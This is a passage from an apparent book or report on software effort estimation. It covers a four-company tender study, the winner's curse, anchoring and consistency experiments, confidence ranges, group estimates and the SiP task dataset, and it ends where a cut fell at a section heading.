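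The usability rating doesn't match the researchers' own limits. Eighteen people tried out the four systems, which scored 113, 86, 84 and 117. The researchers report a standard deviation of 17 per cent of the average, which gives a consistency score of about 5.9, or medium by those limits. Usability was still more consistent than reliability (2.1) or maintainability (about 2.2), perhaps because the specification covered it in more detail. The companies had to make the user interface similar to Simula's existing web system, but the specification set no requirements for code quality.

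The researchers assessed reliability by the defects found once the systems were in use, giving serious ones more weight. Only one defect appeared in more than one system. To assess maintainability, two experienced developers inspected the code separately and reached similar conclusions. The researchers also measured the code's structure.

A wide range of prices would do little harm if clients could rely on getting more when they paid more. The researchers therefore used common industry assumptions to predict results from each company's resources and planned process, then compared these predictions with the actual results. C and D performed roughly as expected. A built a better system than expected but took longer, and B, with the second-highest price, did worse than expected on most counts. Anda and colleagues conclude that the bids predicted the outcomes "to some extent", which is generous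 given that only two of the four companies matched expectations.

### Why the numbers differed

The bids may differ because the companies read the specification differently, planned different ways of working, set different hourly rates or misjudged the work, among other possible reasons. The study can distinguish between some of these explanations.

Different readings of the specification contributed to the spread among the 35 bids, since some companies proposed to adapt an existing product. They explain much less of the difference between the four finished projects, because the four systems did almost the same things. Simula tested each system thoroughly before accepting it and told the companies not to add extra functions. The companies could still interpret for themselves how good the code should be. In interviews before delivery, C's team said it was too costly to plan for future changes,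 while D's said they had focused on code quality.

Hourly rates explain little of the price difference between the four companies. Dividing each price by the company's own estimate gives about 700 kroner an hour for A, C and D and about 1,060 for B. D's price was more than six times C's because D estimated more than six times as many hours. The prices could still be strategic, because a company that wants the contract can lower its estimated hours instead of its rate. We can't tell from the bid whether C believed the work would take 100 hours or thought that 70,000 kroner would win the contract. C received about 160 kroner for each hour it actually worked.

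D estimated 6.5 times as many hours as C but actually used only 1.9 times as many. The remaining factor of 3.4 arose because C underestimated its work so much more than D did. Across the four companies, the highest estimate was 6.5 times the lowest, while the highest actual effort was only 2.2 times the lowest. So most of the disagreement in the estimates, at least in proportional terms, came from error or deliberate underbidding.

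Even so, one team used more than twice as many hours as another to build the same functions. Anda, Benestad and Hove attribute this to development process and emphasis on code quality. They say B and D followed heavy processes with much analysis and design, while A and C mostly wrote code and fixed it as they went. B and D also used the most hours, which fits this description well.

The quality results fit this explanation less well. A used 356 fewer hours than B, yet its system was as reliable, easier to use and easier to maintain, so any extra hours B spent on quality had little effect. The companion study classes A's process as rather light, but the main study describes A as putting a strong emphasis on process. With only one project per company, the researchers can't separate the effect of process from the effects of part-time work, split offices or differences in skill that the developers'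 CVs did not show.

Differences in productivity can be much larger when the developers have not been matched. Anda and colleagues calculated that the hours spent on 80 versions of one small program, written in several languages, had a standard deviation larger than their average. Jørgensen knows of no good way to predict such differences, except perhaps by having candidates do a realistic programming task first.

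The study also has only one final bid from each company, so some of the spread between companies may be inconsistency that would appear even if the same person estimated the job twice.

### One component count, four efforts

Anda, Benestad and Hove also estimated the system with use case points, a component count modelled on function points. The method weights each use case by its number of transactions, each roughly a user action and the system's response. A use case with up to three transactions gets 5 points, one with four to seven gets 10, and a larger one gets 15. The estimator then adds 1 to 3 points for each type of user or outside system that interacts with the software.

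Simula's system had eight small use cases and one medium one, which gives 50 points, and three types of user or outside system worth another 7. The estimator multiplies the total by a technical factor for things like security and reusable code, an environmental factor for the team and its working conditions, and a number of hours per point. The researchers rated the technical demands as trivial and the teams as well qualified, which gave

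$$57 \times 0.6 \times 0.605 \times 20 \approx 413 \text{ hours}$$

Company C's actual effort was 431 hours, 4 per cent above the count-based estimate. A used 42 per cent more than the estimate, D twice the estimate and B 2.3 times. The count-based estimate was still closer to actual effort than the companies' own estimates in every case except D's.

The near-perfect match with C is partly due to using 20 hours per point. Published recommendations range from 20 to 36, and the researchers chose the minimum because the project looked simple. At 36 hours per point, the estimate would have been about 745 hours, which is closer to D and B but far too high for C.

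The transaction count was better at ranking the parts of the system. Across the nine use cases and four companies, the correlation between the number of transactions and the recorded hours was 0.73. The function for creating or editing a study had the most transactions and took the most hours at every company. But a report that took Company A 57 hours to produce took Company B 143, and the count can't predict that difference because it is the same for both companies.

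The correction factors didn't help much. Raising the two ratings for reusable and easily changed code from the minimum to the maximum increases the estimate by about 16 per cent, to 482 hours, while the actual efforts differed by more than 100 per cent. The researchers gave all four companies the same medium rating for part-time staff, but D's developers worked full time. Setting D's rating to zero makes its estimate less accurate, lowering it to about 350 hours when D used 829.

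Anyone who forecasts from the specification alone has to give the same number for all four companies, whatever formula they use. The number with the smallest maximum relative error is about 592 hours, which is still 37 per cent wrong for both B and C. To do better, the estimator would need to know something about the company that would do the work.

### The winner's curse

Disagreement between bidders also causes overruns. Suppose a job will take 1,000 hours whoever does it, and five companies estimate 700, 850, 1,000, 1,150 and 1,300 hours. The estimates average 1,000 hours, so as a group they are unbiased. If all five companies charge the same per hour and the client takes the lowest bid, the company that estimated 700 wins, and the project overruns by 43 per cent.

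More bidders make the underestimate worse. If the client asks one of the five companies at random, the estimate averages 1,000 hours. The lower of two estimates averages 850, the lowest of three averages 775, and the lowest of all five is always 700. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner tends to be the company that underestimated the job most.

In practice a low estimate can also be a sign of a fast team. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula that allows for this, still assuming that the bidders are right on average:

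$$\text{expected shortfall} = \left(1 - \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{actual}}}{\sigma_{\text{estimate}}}\right)(1 - w)$$

Here $w$ is the winning estimate divided by the average estimate, $\rho$ is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. In his example the correlation is 0.6, the estimates vary twice as much as the actual efforts, and the winner's estimate is half the average. The shortfall is then (1 − 0.3) × 0.5, or 35 per cent.

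That percentage is a share of the average estimate. If the bidders' estimates average 1,000 hours and the winner estimates 500, the job should take about 850 hours, because only 150 hours of the 500-hour difference reflect a faster team. The job would then overrun the winner's estimate by 350 hours, or 70 per cent.

Jørgensen (2013), in *The influence of selection bias on effort overruns in software development projects*, tested the idea on software professionals who estimated and then completed the same tasks. His slides, *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*, report that there were 20 developers and five tasks, and that lower estimates were more likely to be overrun. He concludes that selection can explain much of the overrun in software projects, though he concedes that the evidence from real projects could have other explanations.

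The winning bidder may lose money even after building in a profit margin. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2005), in *Over-Optimism in Software Development Projects*, simulated bidding rounds to see how the number of bidders and the uncertainty about cost affect profit. In a simulation that Jørgensen describes, every company aimed for a 25 per cent profit, but in several realistic scenarios the winner made a substantial loss with only five competent bidders. He recommends choosing two or three companies on competence alone and asking only those for a price.

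The client can suffer too, because a company that is losing money may cut quality. Jørgensen examined 111,487 projects on vWorker, an online marketplace for small software jobs. Each project had at least two bidders and a price of at least 100 dollars. Choosing a bid 25 per cent below the average was associated with 9 per cent more failed projects when provider skill was the same. He counted a project as failed if the client gave it a very poor rating or the two sides cancelled it after a dispute.

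If choosing bids by price causes much of the underestimation, there should be less of it where nobody competes for the work. Jørgensen reports that in-house development shows no general tendency to underestimate effort, and sometimes a tendency to overestimate it. This is consistent with the winner's curse but doesn't prove it, since in-house teams may also find it easier to drop a function or agree on a simpler solution when they run short of hours.

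Selection can't fully explain the low estimates in Simula's tender, because the bidders as a group estimated too low. Their estimates averaged 275 hours, but the team that used the least effort needed 431. The highest estimate, 654 hours, was less than two of the four companies used. Some bidders may have cut their estimates because they expected others to bid low, a reason in-house developers don't have.

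## Experiments on how developers reach a number

In a tender, nobody can tell whether a company gave a low estimate because of the specification, the price the client hinted at, or chance. Experiments can separate these influences because the researcher decides what each developer reads before estimating. Asking the developers is less reliable. In *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen argues that the step from understanding the work to giving a number of hours is particularly poorly understood and hard to analyse.

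### The same task, a month apart

The simplest experiment is to ask the same person to estimate the same task twice. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, paid seven experienced consultants to estimate changes to a web-based system they had all worked on in an earlier experiment. The consultants attended three half-day sessions about a month apart and estimated 20 tasks in each. They weren't told that six of the tasks appeared in two sessions.

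The researchers divided the larger of the two answers by the smaller and subtracted one, so 10 hours followed by 15 is a difference of 50 per cent. Across the 42 pairs of answers, the mean difference was 71 per cent and the median 50 per cent. All seven consultants had at least one task where one answer was at least double the other. One consultant estimated a task at 80 hours and later at 30, and raised the estimate for another task from 8 hours to 25.

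The consultants' first estimates for the repeated tasks add up to 411 hours and their second estimates to 416, so the differences were almost entirely inconsistency rather than a shift towards caution or optimism. Some of this inconsistency cancels out when tasks are added together. The median difference between the first and second rounds was 50 per cent for a single task but 36 per cent for the total of a consultant's six tasks.

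Inconsistency on this scale limits how accurate an estimate can be. Grimstad and Jørgensen calculated that even if the actual effort always fell exactly halfway between a consultant's two answers, so that there was no bias, the mean relative error would still be about 20 per cent.

Seven people and six small tasks are not much evidence, but the conditions should have favoured consistent estimates. The specifications were clearer than usual, and six of the seven said they had spent at least as much time as they normally would. The inconsistency also persisted in larger tasks. The mean difference between the two answers was 93 per cent for tasks where both were above eight hours and 68 per cent for the rest. The researchers had picked three accurate and three inaccurate estimators from the earlier experiment, but found no clear sign that the accurate ones were more consistent.

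### Numbers that developers see first

Some influences on estimates are less random. One is an anchor, a number that a person sees before estimating and that pulls the estimate towards it. In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

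In an experiment published with Easterbrook in 2005, Aranda asked 23 people, mostly graduate students in computer science, how many months it would take to deliver a system for analysing foreign trade statistics. This is calendar time, not effort, but the judgement is similar. Everyone read the same documents except for one remark by a manager at the client, who admitted to having no experience with software projects. In one version the manager guessed about 2 months, in another about 20 months, and in the third the manager offered no guess.

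The average estimates were 6.8 months with the low guess, 8.3 months with no guess and 17.4 months with the high guess. People with real estimation experience gave similar answers (7.8, 9.0 and 17.8). Asking for a margin of error didn't remove the effect. On average, the longest duration the low group considered possible was 8.7 months, while the shortest the high group considered possible was 12.8. The small difference between the low guess and no guess could be due to chance, as only six people were given no guess.

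Customers' expectations have a similar effect on professionals. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes an experiment at an estimation seminar. Some participants read that the customer considered 1,000 hours reasonable for the system, others read that the customer considered 50 hours reasonable, and a control group read nothing about the customer's expectations. The first two groups also read that the customer knew very little about the effort involved and that they must not let the figure influence them.

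They averaged 555 hours with the high figure, 456 with none and 99 with the low one. None of the participants felt that the figure had affected them much, and most said it had not affected them at all. The low figure caused nearly all the distortion in this experiment, whereas the high one did in Aranda's. Aranda suggests that people may already be optimistic when nobody gives them a number, so a low anchor would change little, but that clearly wasn't the case at the seminar.

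Extra information can shift estimates even when it contains no effort figure. Jørgensen describes software engineering students who estimated a task at 117 hours on average from a one-page specification, while others estimated 173 hours from the same text spread over seven pages with wide margins and large type. Professionals who received a specification padded with irrelevant details, such as what other programs the users had on their computers, estimated 39 hours on average, compared with 20 for those who received the plain version. Long specifications usually describe bigger systems, so a developer in a hurry who judges by length will often be right.

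### Forty-six companies outside the laboratory

People at a seminar have little time, work alone and lose nothing if they are wrong, which could make them rely on such cues more than usual. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, therefore hired 46 outsourcing companies, mostly from Eastern Europe and Asia, to estimate the same five projects. The companies didn't know they were in an experiment. They were paid an average of about 1,500 dollars each and knew they would not build the systems, so they could not win a contract by estimating low.

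For each manipulated project, chance decided whether a company received the original specification or an altered one. Jørgensen's slides give the median estimates for three of the changes:

| Change to the specification | Original (hours) | Altered (hours) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text on 3 pages instead of 12 | 330 | 295 | −11% |
| Client mentions a budget worth about 100 hours | 956 | 724 | −24% |
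| Client wants the system built in three weeks | 214 | 142 | −34% |

The fourth change added a note to the specification about how little effort the old system had taken. All four changes lowered the median estimate, but only the short schedule had a large and statistically significant effect. The 2008 slides also described the effect of the client's budget as significant, but the published paper does not.

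Anchors therefore seem to be much weaker outside the laboratory. The 50-hour figure at the seminar was about a ninth of what people estimated without it, and it reduced the average estimate by 78 per cent. The budget in the field experiment was similarly extreme, at about a tenth of the unaffected estimate, but it reduced the median by only 24 per cent. That reduction is still a lot of money on a real contract, but it is small compared with the disagreement between companies, where the highest estimate for each project was between 14 and 68 times the lowest.

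The schedule is the exception, since a short one lowered estimates almost as much in the field as in the laboratory. This is surprising because a rushed project should, if anything, take more effort. In *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, Jørgensen and Grimstad conclude that companies are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant information, but much worse at ignoring information that matters for the project and yet misleads them about the effort. A company might reasonably infer that a client who expects a system in three weeks wants something simple, and estimate a simpler system. Nobody built the systems, so the experiment can't show whether the lower estimates were wrong.

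### Warnings, workshops and formal models

Telling people to ignore a number does not stop it from influencing their estimates, as the seminar experiment showed. Practice may not stop it either. In a laboratory experiment that paid people for accurately estimating how long a task would take, anchors still affected their estimates after they had repeatedly estimated and done the task.

A longer lesson about biases does seem to help. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, asked 410 developers in seven countries how many lines of code per hour they had written on their last project. Each developer first answered one of two randomly assigned questions, either whether the figure was more than 1 line per hour or whether it was less than 200. Neither question gave developers much useful information,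 but which one they got strongly affected their estimates. Just before the task, 118 of the developers attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on biases, including anchoring.

| Median answer (lines per hour) | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| After the question about 200 lines | 100 | 30 |
| After the question about 1 line | 10 | 10 |

Without the workshop, developers given the high anchor gave answers ten times as large as those given the low anchor. With the workshop, their answers were three times as large. The workshop lowered the high-anchor answers but did not improve the low-anchor ones. Correcting the high answers is more useful, because developers who overestimate their productivity will underestimate their effort.

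In practice, a workshop may well have a smaller effect than this. The researchers randomly assigned the anchors but not the workshop, and answers about productivity differed a lot between countries. They left out three countries to make the comparison fairer, but the companies that held workshops may still have differed from the rest. People are also likely to recognise an anchor minutes after hearing a talk on anchoring. Shepperd and colleagues don't know how long the effect lasts and think it could easily be temporary.

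Anchors can affect estimates from formal models because people choose the inputs, even though the customer's expectation is not one of them. Jørgensen and Gruschke, in *Industrial Use of Formal Software Cost Estimation Models*, suspected that many estimates from these models are "expert estimation in disguise". They took five projects that a large Norwegian company had estimated with a version of function points and recalculated each estimate by following the method mechanically.

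| Project | Method followed mechanically (hours) | Company's estimate (hours) | Actual effort (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,112 | 993 | 1,082 |
| 2 | 1,392 | 1,643 | 1,696 |
| 3 | 1,279 | 732 | 841 |
| 4 | 2,720 | 1,970 | 2,531 |
| 5 | 5,898 | 6,240 | 6,048 |

Most of the gap came from the final step, in which the estimator divides the size of the system by a productivity figure. For project 3, the company's records gave a productivity of 0.15 points per hour, but the estimator used 0.26, which cut the estimate by over 40 per cent. The estimator may have had a good reason, or may have started with a number in mind and picked the productivity that produced it. The company's estimate was closer to the actual effort in three of the five projects, but this doesn't prove the adjustments were wise, because the teams were working to those estimates.

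Jørgensen and Gruschke found no study that tested whether anchors affect software estimates made with formal models. The seven people in Aranda's experiment who mainly used a model averaged 12.5 months with the low anchor and 20.7 with the high one, but seven is too few to be conclusive. The most reliable remedy is to keep the anchor away from the estimator. Jørgensen recommends that one person remove misleading and irrelevant material from the specification, and that someone else, who doesn't know what the client hopes to pay, make the estimate. If the result is too high for the budget, the team should cut functions rather than lower the estimate.

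### Asking how much fits into the time

The wording of the question can contain an anchor too. In experiments, software professionals gave lower effort estimates when asked how much of a project they could finish in a set time, such as 40 hours, than when asked how many hours the whole project would take. The two answers should agree, because a developer who expects to finish half the project in 40 hours is in effect estimating 80 hours for all of it.

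Language models showed the same effects when researchers repeated the experiments with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, using 880 prompts built from the user stories (short descriptions of wanted functions) of three open-source projects. The models gave lower estimates when asked how much could be completed in a given number of hours, and that number also acted much like an anchor. Much newer models have replaced all three and may react differently, but a company that uses a model for a neutral second opinion should at least check whether rewording the question changes the estimate.

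*Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on 16 projects. People find it easier to decide which of two tasks is larger than to put a number on one task, but the models predicted these comparisons no better than they predicted the numbers.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A single number is likely to be wrong, so a developer can instead give a minimum and a maximum with a stated level of confidence. If a developer gives many ranges with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent of them should contain the actual effort. Jørgensen, in *Regression Models of Software Development Effort Estimation Accuracy and Bias*, writes that 50 to 60 per cent typically do.

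Evidence from real projects is scarce because companies rarely keep the records. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations. About 30 per cent had used effort ranges for individual activities, but only three projects had logged the actual effort in a way that allowed a comparison. In those projects, 33, 44 and 21 per cent of the ranges contained the actual effort. The developers had not stated a percentage, but they were supposed to choose ranges that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside. In thirteen student projects that used 90 per cent ranges, 62 per cent of the ranges contained the actual effort on average.

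The students may have done better because nobody expected them to be precise and because their course had covered overconfidence. But training has a limited effect. In an earlier experiment by Connolly and Dean, student programmers gave ranges that were meant to contain the actual effort 98 per cent of the time but did so 60 per cent of the time. When the students paid attention to setting the limits, this rose to only about 70 per cent.

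One cause is that people hardly seem to use the confidence percentage they are given. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students for effort ranges on the same programming task, at 50, 75, 90 or 99 per cent confidence depending on the group. The table shows the median width of the ranges as a multiple of the estimated effort, next to the widths that a bell curve would require if the 50 per cent group's ranges were the right width.

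| Confidence | Width given | Width required |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Students asked for a range they were 99% sure of gave slightly narrower ranges than students asked for one they were 50% sure of. Each student saw only one percentage, so this doesn't mean they couldn't tell the two apart. If asked for both, they would probably have given a wider range for 99%.

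Another cause is that narrow ranges look competent. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range would come across as "a total lack of competence" and be useless to the project manager. The developer may well have been right, since Aranda cites a study in which managers preferred estimators who gave narrow, wrong ranges to those who gave wide, correct ones.

A manager also can't use the width of a range to see which estimates are risky. In the three industrial projects, activities with wide ranges were estimated about as accurately as those with narrow ones. A formula is not much better at identifying risky estimates. Jørgensen collected data on 49 tasks at a Norwegian web company and looked for features that predicted how inaccurate an estimate would be. The best model used the estimator's role, whether the estimator would help do the work, and whether the customer cared most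 about speed, but explained only about 11 per cent of the variation.

### Building a range from past errors

Jørgensen and Sjøberg, in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, propose to leave the width of the range to the records. The method assumes that the errors in earlier estimates show how large the next error could be. In a simple form, it works like this for a developer with 19 finished tasks:

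1. For each task, divide the actual effort by the estimate. A task estimated at 10 hours that took 15 gets a ratio of 1.5.
2. Sort the ratios. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.5.
3. Estimate the new task in the usual way, say at 200 hours.
4. Multiply the estimate by the lowest and the highest ratio. The range is 120 to 500 hours.

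The range from the lowest to the highest of the 19 ratios is a 90 per cent range. If the new task is like the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the sorted list: below the lowest ratio, in one of the 18 gaps, or above the highest. Two of these places lie outside the range, so the chance of falling inside it is 18 in 20. A developer with 39 finished tasks can drop the most extreme ratio at each end and still have a 90 per cent range, which then depends less on a single extreme task.

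The middle ratio in the list is 1.1, which means a typical task takes 10 per cent more hours than estimated, so 220 hours is a better central figure than 200. The range extends 80 hours below the estimate and 300 above it. A developer working from intuition might have given a range of 170 to 240 hours.

A range often has to be as wide as 120 to 500 hours to reflect the real uncertainty, though people may find a range that wide too vague to be useful. Jørgensen and colleagues calculated that the ranges in one of the industrial projects would have had to be about 3.0 times as wide as the estimate to contain 90 per cent of the actual efforts. Their average width was 0.35 times the estimate.

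A weakness of the method is that it treats every new task as an average one. A developer who knows that a task is routine, or that it depends on an unfamiliar library, can adjust the range only by choosing which old tasks to compare it with. Jørgensen describes a choice between human ranges that are too narrow and model-based ranges that can be too wide to be useful. The method also requires records of both estimates and actual hours, which most of those 100 projects didn't keep.

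### Combining independent estimates

The most common advice for improving expert judgement is to ask more than one expert. If $n$ people estimate independently, and each has the same bias and the same variance, the error of their average is

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

Averaging several developers' estimates reduces the variance but not the bias. If developers estimating a 100-hour job have no bias but a variance of 1,000, a single estimate typically misses by about 32 hours and the average of four by about 16. If their estimates are instead 30 hours too low on average, with a variance of 250, a single estimate misses by about 34 hours and the average of four by about 31. Averaging a hundred estimates would still leave an error of about 30 hours, because the developers all tend to underestimate.

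Averaging several people's estimates can make them much more consistent. In Grimstad and Jørgensen's experiment, seven consultants estimated the same tasks twice, and an individual's two estimates of a task differed by 71 per cent on average. When all seven consultants' estimates for each task are averaged, the first and second averages differ by only about 13 per cent. The consultants never carried out these tasks, so the averages could still all be too low.

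Jørgensen and colleagues ran an experiment in which the estimates did share a bias. Twenty professionals from one company formed five teams, each with an engagement manager who dealt with contracts and customers, a project manager, a developer and a user interface designer. The participants first estimated a project separately, then each team discussed it and agreed on an estimate. They didn't know that the company had already finished the project, which had taken about 2,400 hours.

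All 20 individual estimates were too low, so any average of them would have been too low as well. They ranged from 220 to 2,286 hours, with a mean of 1,088. Discussion improved the estimates, raising the average to 1,548 hours for the teams, 42 per cent higher. One team agreed on 1,339 hours, although its highest individual estimate was 914. Moløkken-Østvold also concluded from a controlled experiment that unstructured group discussion can reduce optimism.

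A likely reason is that the members remembered different parts of the work. The developers, who broke the project into the most detailed lists of tasks, averaged 665 hours, while the engagement managers averaged 1,487. An estimate built from a detailed list will be too low if the list omits tasks, and people who think of the project as a whole are less likely to overlook testing or meetings. If this is right, a team of four developers would gain less from talking, because they would tend to forget the same things.

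Even after discussion, the teams' estimates were a third below the actual effort of 2,400 hours. Their 90 per cent ranges were no wider than the individual ones, and only two of the five contained the actual effort, compared with two of 20 among the individuals. The improvement came from higher estimates. These results come from a single project, which may have taken more effort than it needed to, although its project leader recalled no exceptional problems.

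Delphi and planning poker are meant to combine the benefits of independence and discussion. In the Delphi method, experts estimate separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. In planning poker, everyone reveals their estimates on cards at the same moment. Both methods stop the first person to speak, or the most senior one, from anchoring everyone else, but they don't help if the customer's budget is on the first page of the specification, because everyone sees that anchor before estimating.

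The team experiment shows that discussion can help, but it used neither cards nor anonymity, so it can't show whether these add anything. Other evidence on combining estimates is mixed. In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen lists it among twelve recommended practices and reports evidence in its favour. But in one study he reviews, of 145 maintenance tasks, the average of two methods, such as an expert's estimate and a formula's, was no more accurate than the expert's estimate alone, perhaps because the company combined methods mainly on its harder projects. For effort ranges, one comparison found discussion better than a mechanical rule, because it gave narrower ranges that contained the actual effort just as often.

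*An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (Bui, Dam and Hoda, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that can each give an estimate, explain it and discuss it with developers until the group agrees. Practitioners who tried it were overwhelmingly positive, but their approval doesn't show that the estimates were accurate. Agents that run on the same model probably share its biases, so agreement among them would mean less than agreement among people with different jobs. An agent's estimate could also anchor the developers' estimates, which is a good reason to reveal them all at the same time.

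## Ten thousand task estimates from one company

In most of these experiments nobody did the work being estimated, so they show what raises or lowers an estimate but not how far it is from the time the work takes. Measuring that error requires a company to record both the estimates and the actual hours for its ordinary tasks, year after year. Software in Partnership (SiP), which built back-office systems for the Lloyd's of London insurance market, did this from 2004 to 2014.

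*A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) is a discussion between Derek Jones, a researcher who collects software engineering data, and Stephen Cullum, who ran SiP. Jones presents the patterns he found in the data, and Cullum explains what was happening in the office at the time, context that most datasets lack.

The data cover 10,266 tasks, 22 developers and 20 project codes. According to *Detailed management data on 1,211 software projects* (2026), a post on Jones's blog Shape of Code, only two sizeable public datasets of this kind existed until spring 2026, when a much larger one, with 679,904 tasks, was released.

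### How SiP kept its records

SiP wrote its own task-tracking program, called Clarity. A developer picked up a task, read the requirements and entered an estimate in hours for the client. Once the client approved the estimate, the program locked it, and the developers logged their hours against the task for billing. Every Friday the team reviewed which estimates had been accurate and which had not.

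Conditions for estimating at SiP were close to ideal. For 86 per cent of tasks, a single developer made the estimate and did the work. About nine in ten tasks started on the day of the estimate, and SiP had no rival bidders to undercut.

The logged hours are less precise than they look. Clarity had a timer, but developers kept forgetting to switch it on or off, so they entered their hours at the end of the day. Anyone who hadn't accounted for seven hours got increasingly insistent emails from five o'clock. Some developers also left a task open and kept logging recurring work to it. One such task was estimated at 14 hours and had almost 113 hours logged.

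### Hits and misses

Shape of Code reports that 37 per cent of the 8,252 finished tasks took exactly the estimated hours, 30 per cent took more and 33 per cent took less. The share of exact matches is suspiciously high. A developer who vaguely remembers spending two hours on a task, and knows the estimate was two hours, will probably record two hours as the actual time.

Jones puts 68 per cent of tasks within a factor of two of their estimate and 95 per cent within a factor of four. A task estimated at four hours would take between two and eight hours about two times in three, and between one and sixteen hours 19 times in 20. He took these figures from the error bands of a formula fitted to the data, not from a count of tasks. The bands assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Such a curve has no spike for tasks that took exactly as long as estimated, so the true shares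 could be somewhat different.

Nichols and Jones (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, found wider bands when they analysed tasks from 45 software projects. The 68 per cent band runs from 0.29 to 2.4 times the estimate, and the 95 per cent band from 0.1 to 6.5 times. In both datasets, accuracy depended on who made the estimate, which project the task belonged to, and how much people relied on round numbers.

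### Round numbers

Six values account for 54 per cent of all the SiP estimates. Developers estimated 1,525 tasks at exactly one hour. Estimates also peak at 7, 14, 21 and 28 hours, because SiP's working day had seven hours and people were evidently thinking in days. More than 300 estimates are for 35 hours, a full working week. Many estimates are for five or seven hours, but very few are for six.

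Rounding makes estimates somewhat less accurate. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.4 hours on average, so 1.4 would have been a better figure for planning. Cullum told Jones that, had he known this, he would have told developers to add half an hour to most small tasks. He would also have watched the clients closely, since they might have seen the change as a way to get more money out of them. Jones suspects that clients find round numbers more believable, and Cullum agreed that his team had picked up its clients' way of thinking without noticing.

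### Small tasks and large tasks

Jones and Cullum found that this formula fits the finished tasks fairly well:

$$\text{actual hours} = 1.1 \times \text{estimated hours}^{\,0.87}$$

In the formula, estimated and actual times are equal at about two hours. Tasks with lower estimates tend to take longer than estimated, and tasks with higher estimates tend to take less time. For small tasks, the plain averages are higher than the formula predicts because a few tasks ran far over. Tasks estimated at two hours took 3.3 hours on average, while those estimated at 100 hours took 63.

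Small tasks may run over because developers don't spend long studying a one-hour job and so miss the pitfalls. Cullum adds that an interruption adds proportionally more time to a short task. He says the team deliberately added 5 to 20 per cent to its estimates for large tasks because it had learned that clients forgive early delivery more easily than late delivery. But a 20 per cent buffer would only raise an estimate from 83 hours to 100, so it can't explain an average of 63 hours.

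Part of the pattern probably comes from sorting the tasks by their estimates. Suppose developers are unbiased but inconsistent, so that they sometimes estimate 100 hours for a 60-hour task and sometimes for a 150-hour one. A company has many more 60-hour tasks than 150-hour ones, so most of these mistaken estimates will be for the smaller tasks, and the tasks estimated at 100 hours will seem overestimated as a group. If we sort the same tasks by actual hours instead, the longest ones will seem underestimated, because tasks that went badly end up in that group. This may be why earlier studies cited by Jørgensen found the opposite result, with people overestimating small tasks and underestimating large ones.

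### Practice and feedback

Jones found no improvement in the developers' estimates over the ten years, even though estimates were locked in advance and reviewed every Friday. He fitted a separate formula for each developer, with the number of earlier tasks as an extra input. The results implied that some developers increasingly overestimated as they gained experience while others increasingly underestimated, which he found hard to believe. A formula fitted to the tasks before 2009 was almost the same as one fitted to the tasks after.

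In a 2024 summary, Shape of Code's *Employment in the software business*, Jones extends this to almost all the datasets he has seen on short in-house tasks, and says that accuracy does not change with practice. He offers several possible reasons:

- The work itself may vary too much for anyone to predict it better.
- Developers may prefer to spend their time learning other things, such as the client's business.
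- They may get faster and lower their estimates to match, so the error stays the same even though they have learned a lot.

Jones's test for SiP can detect whether a developer's estimates drift higher or lower relative to the actual hours, but not whether they scatter less. A developer whose errors shrank from 50 to 20 per cent in both directions could show no trend.

Cullum did see some learning when he sorted the tasks by quarter into those with accurate estimates, those estimated too high and those estimated too low. Accuracy improved during the first five years, when SiP was building its main product. After that the company mostly supported finished products, and overestimates came to dominate. He thought the team had learned what was useful at each stage, since clients watched the estimates closely during development and cared much less afterwards. His count ignores the size of the misses,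 so it doesn't settle whether the team learned to estimate better either.

Some evidence suggests that feedback matters more than practice. Without knowing their identities, Jones found two people at SiP who consistently estimated too low. Both worked in sales and client management, where nobody reviewed their estimates each week. They may have been optimistic for other reasons, and two people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Jørgensen reports that a different way of asking for effort ranges removed overconfidence in experiments with immediate and precise feedback. His early results from real projects suggested a smaller benefit where feedback came late or not at all, as is the case for most developers.

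Knowing about past errors doesn't seem to be enough to make estimators correct for them. In Jørgensen's study of 49 tasks at a Norwegian web company, estimators first rated their own record on similar tasks. Those who admitted to typical errors above 20 per cent then underestimated more than the others. According to his model, project leaders with a good record underestimated by 12 per cent of the actual effort on average, and those with a poor record by 39 per cent. Some may not have wanted to correct their estimates, since the company's project leaders explained that a slightly low estimate pushes people to work efficiently.

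The estimators said that having recently done nearly the same task helped them estimate accurately. One task took 422 hours against an estimate of 420, and the estimator explained that the company had just done a similar job for the same customer. Another, an update that the company carried out three times a year, took 48 hours against an estimate of 50.

### Why the errors don't cancel

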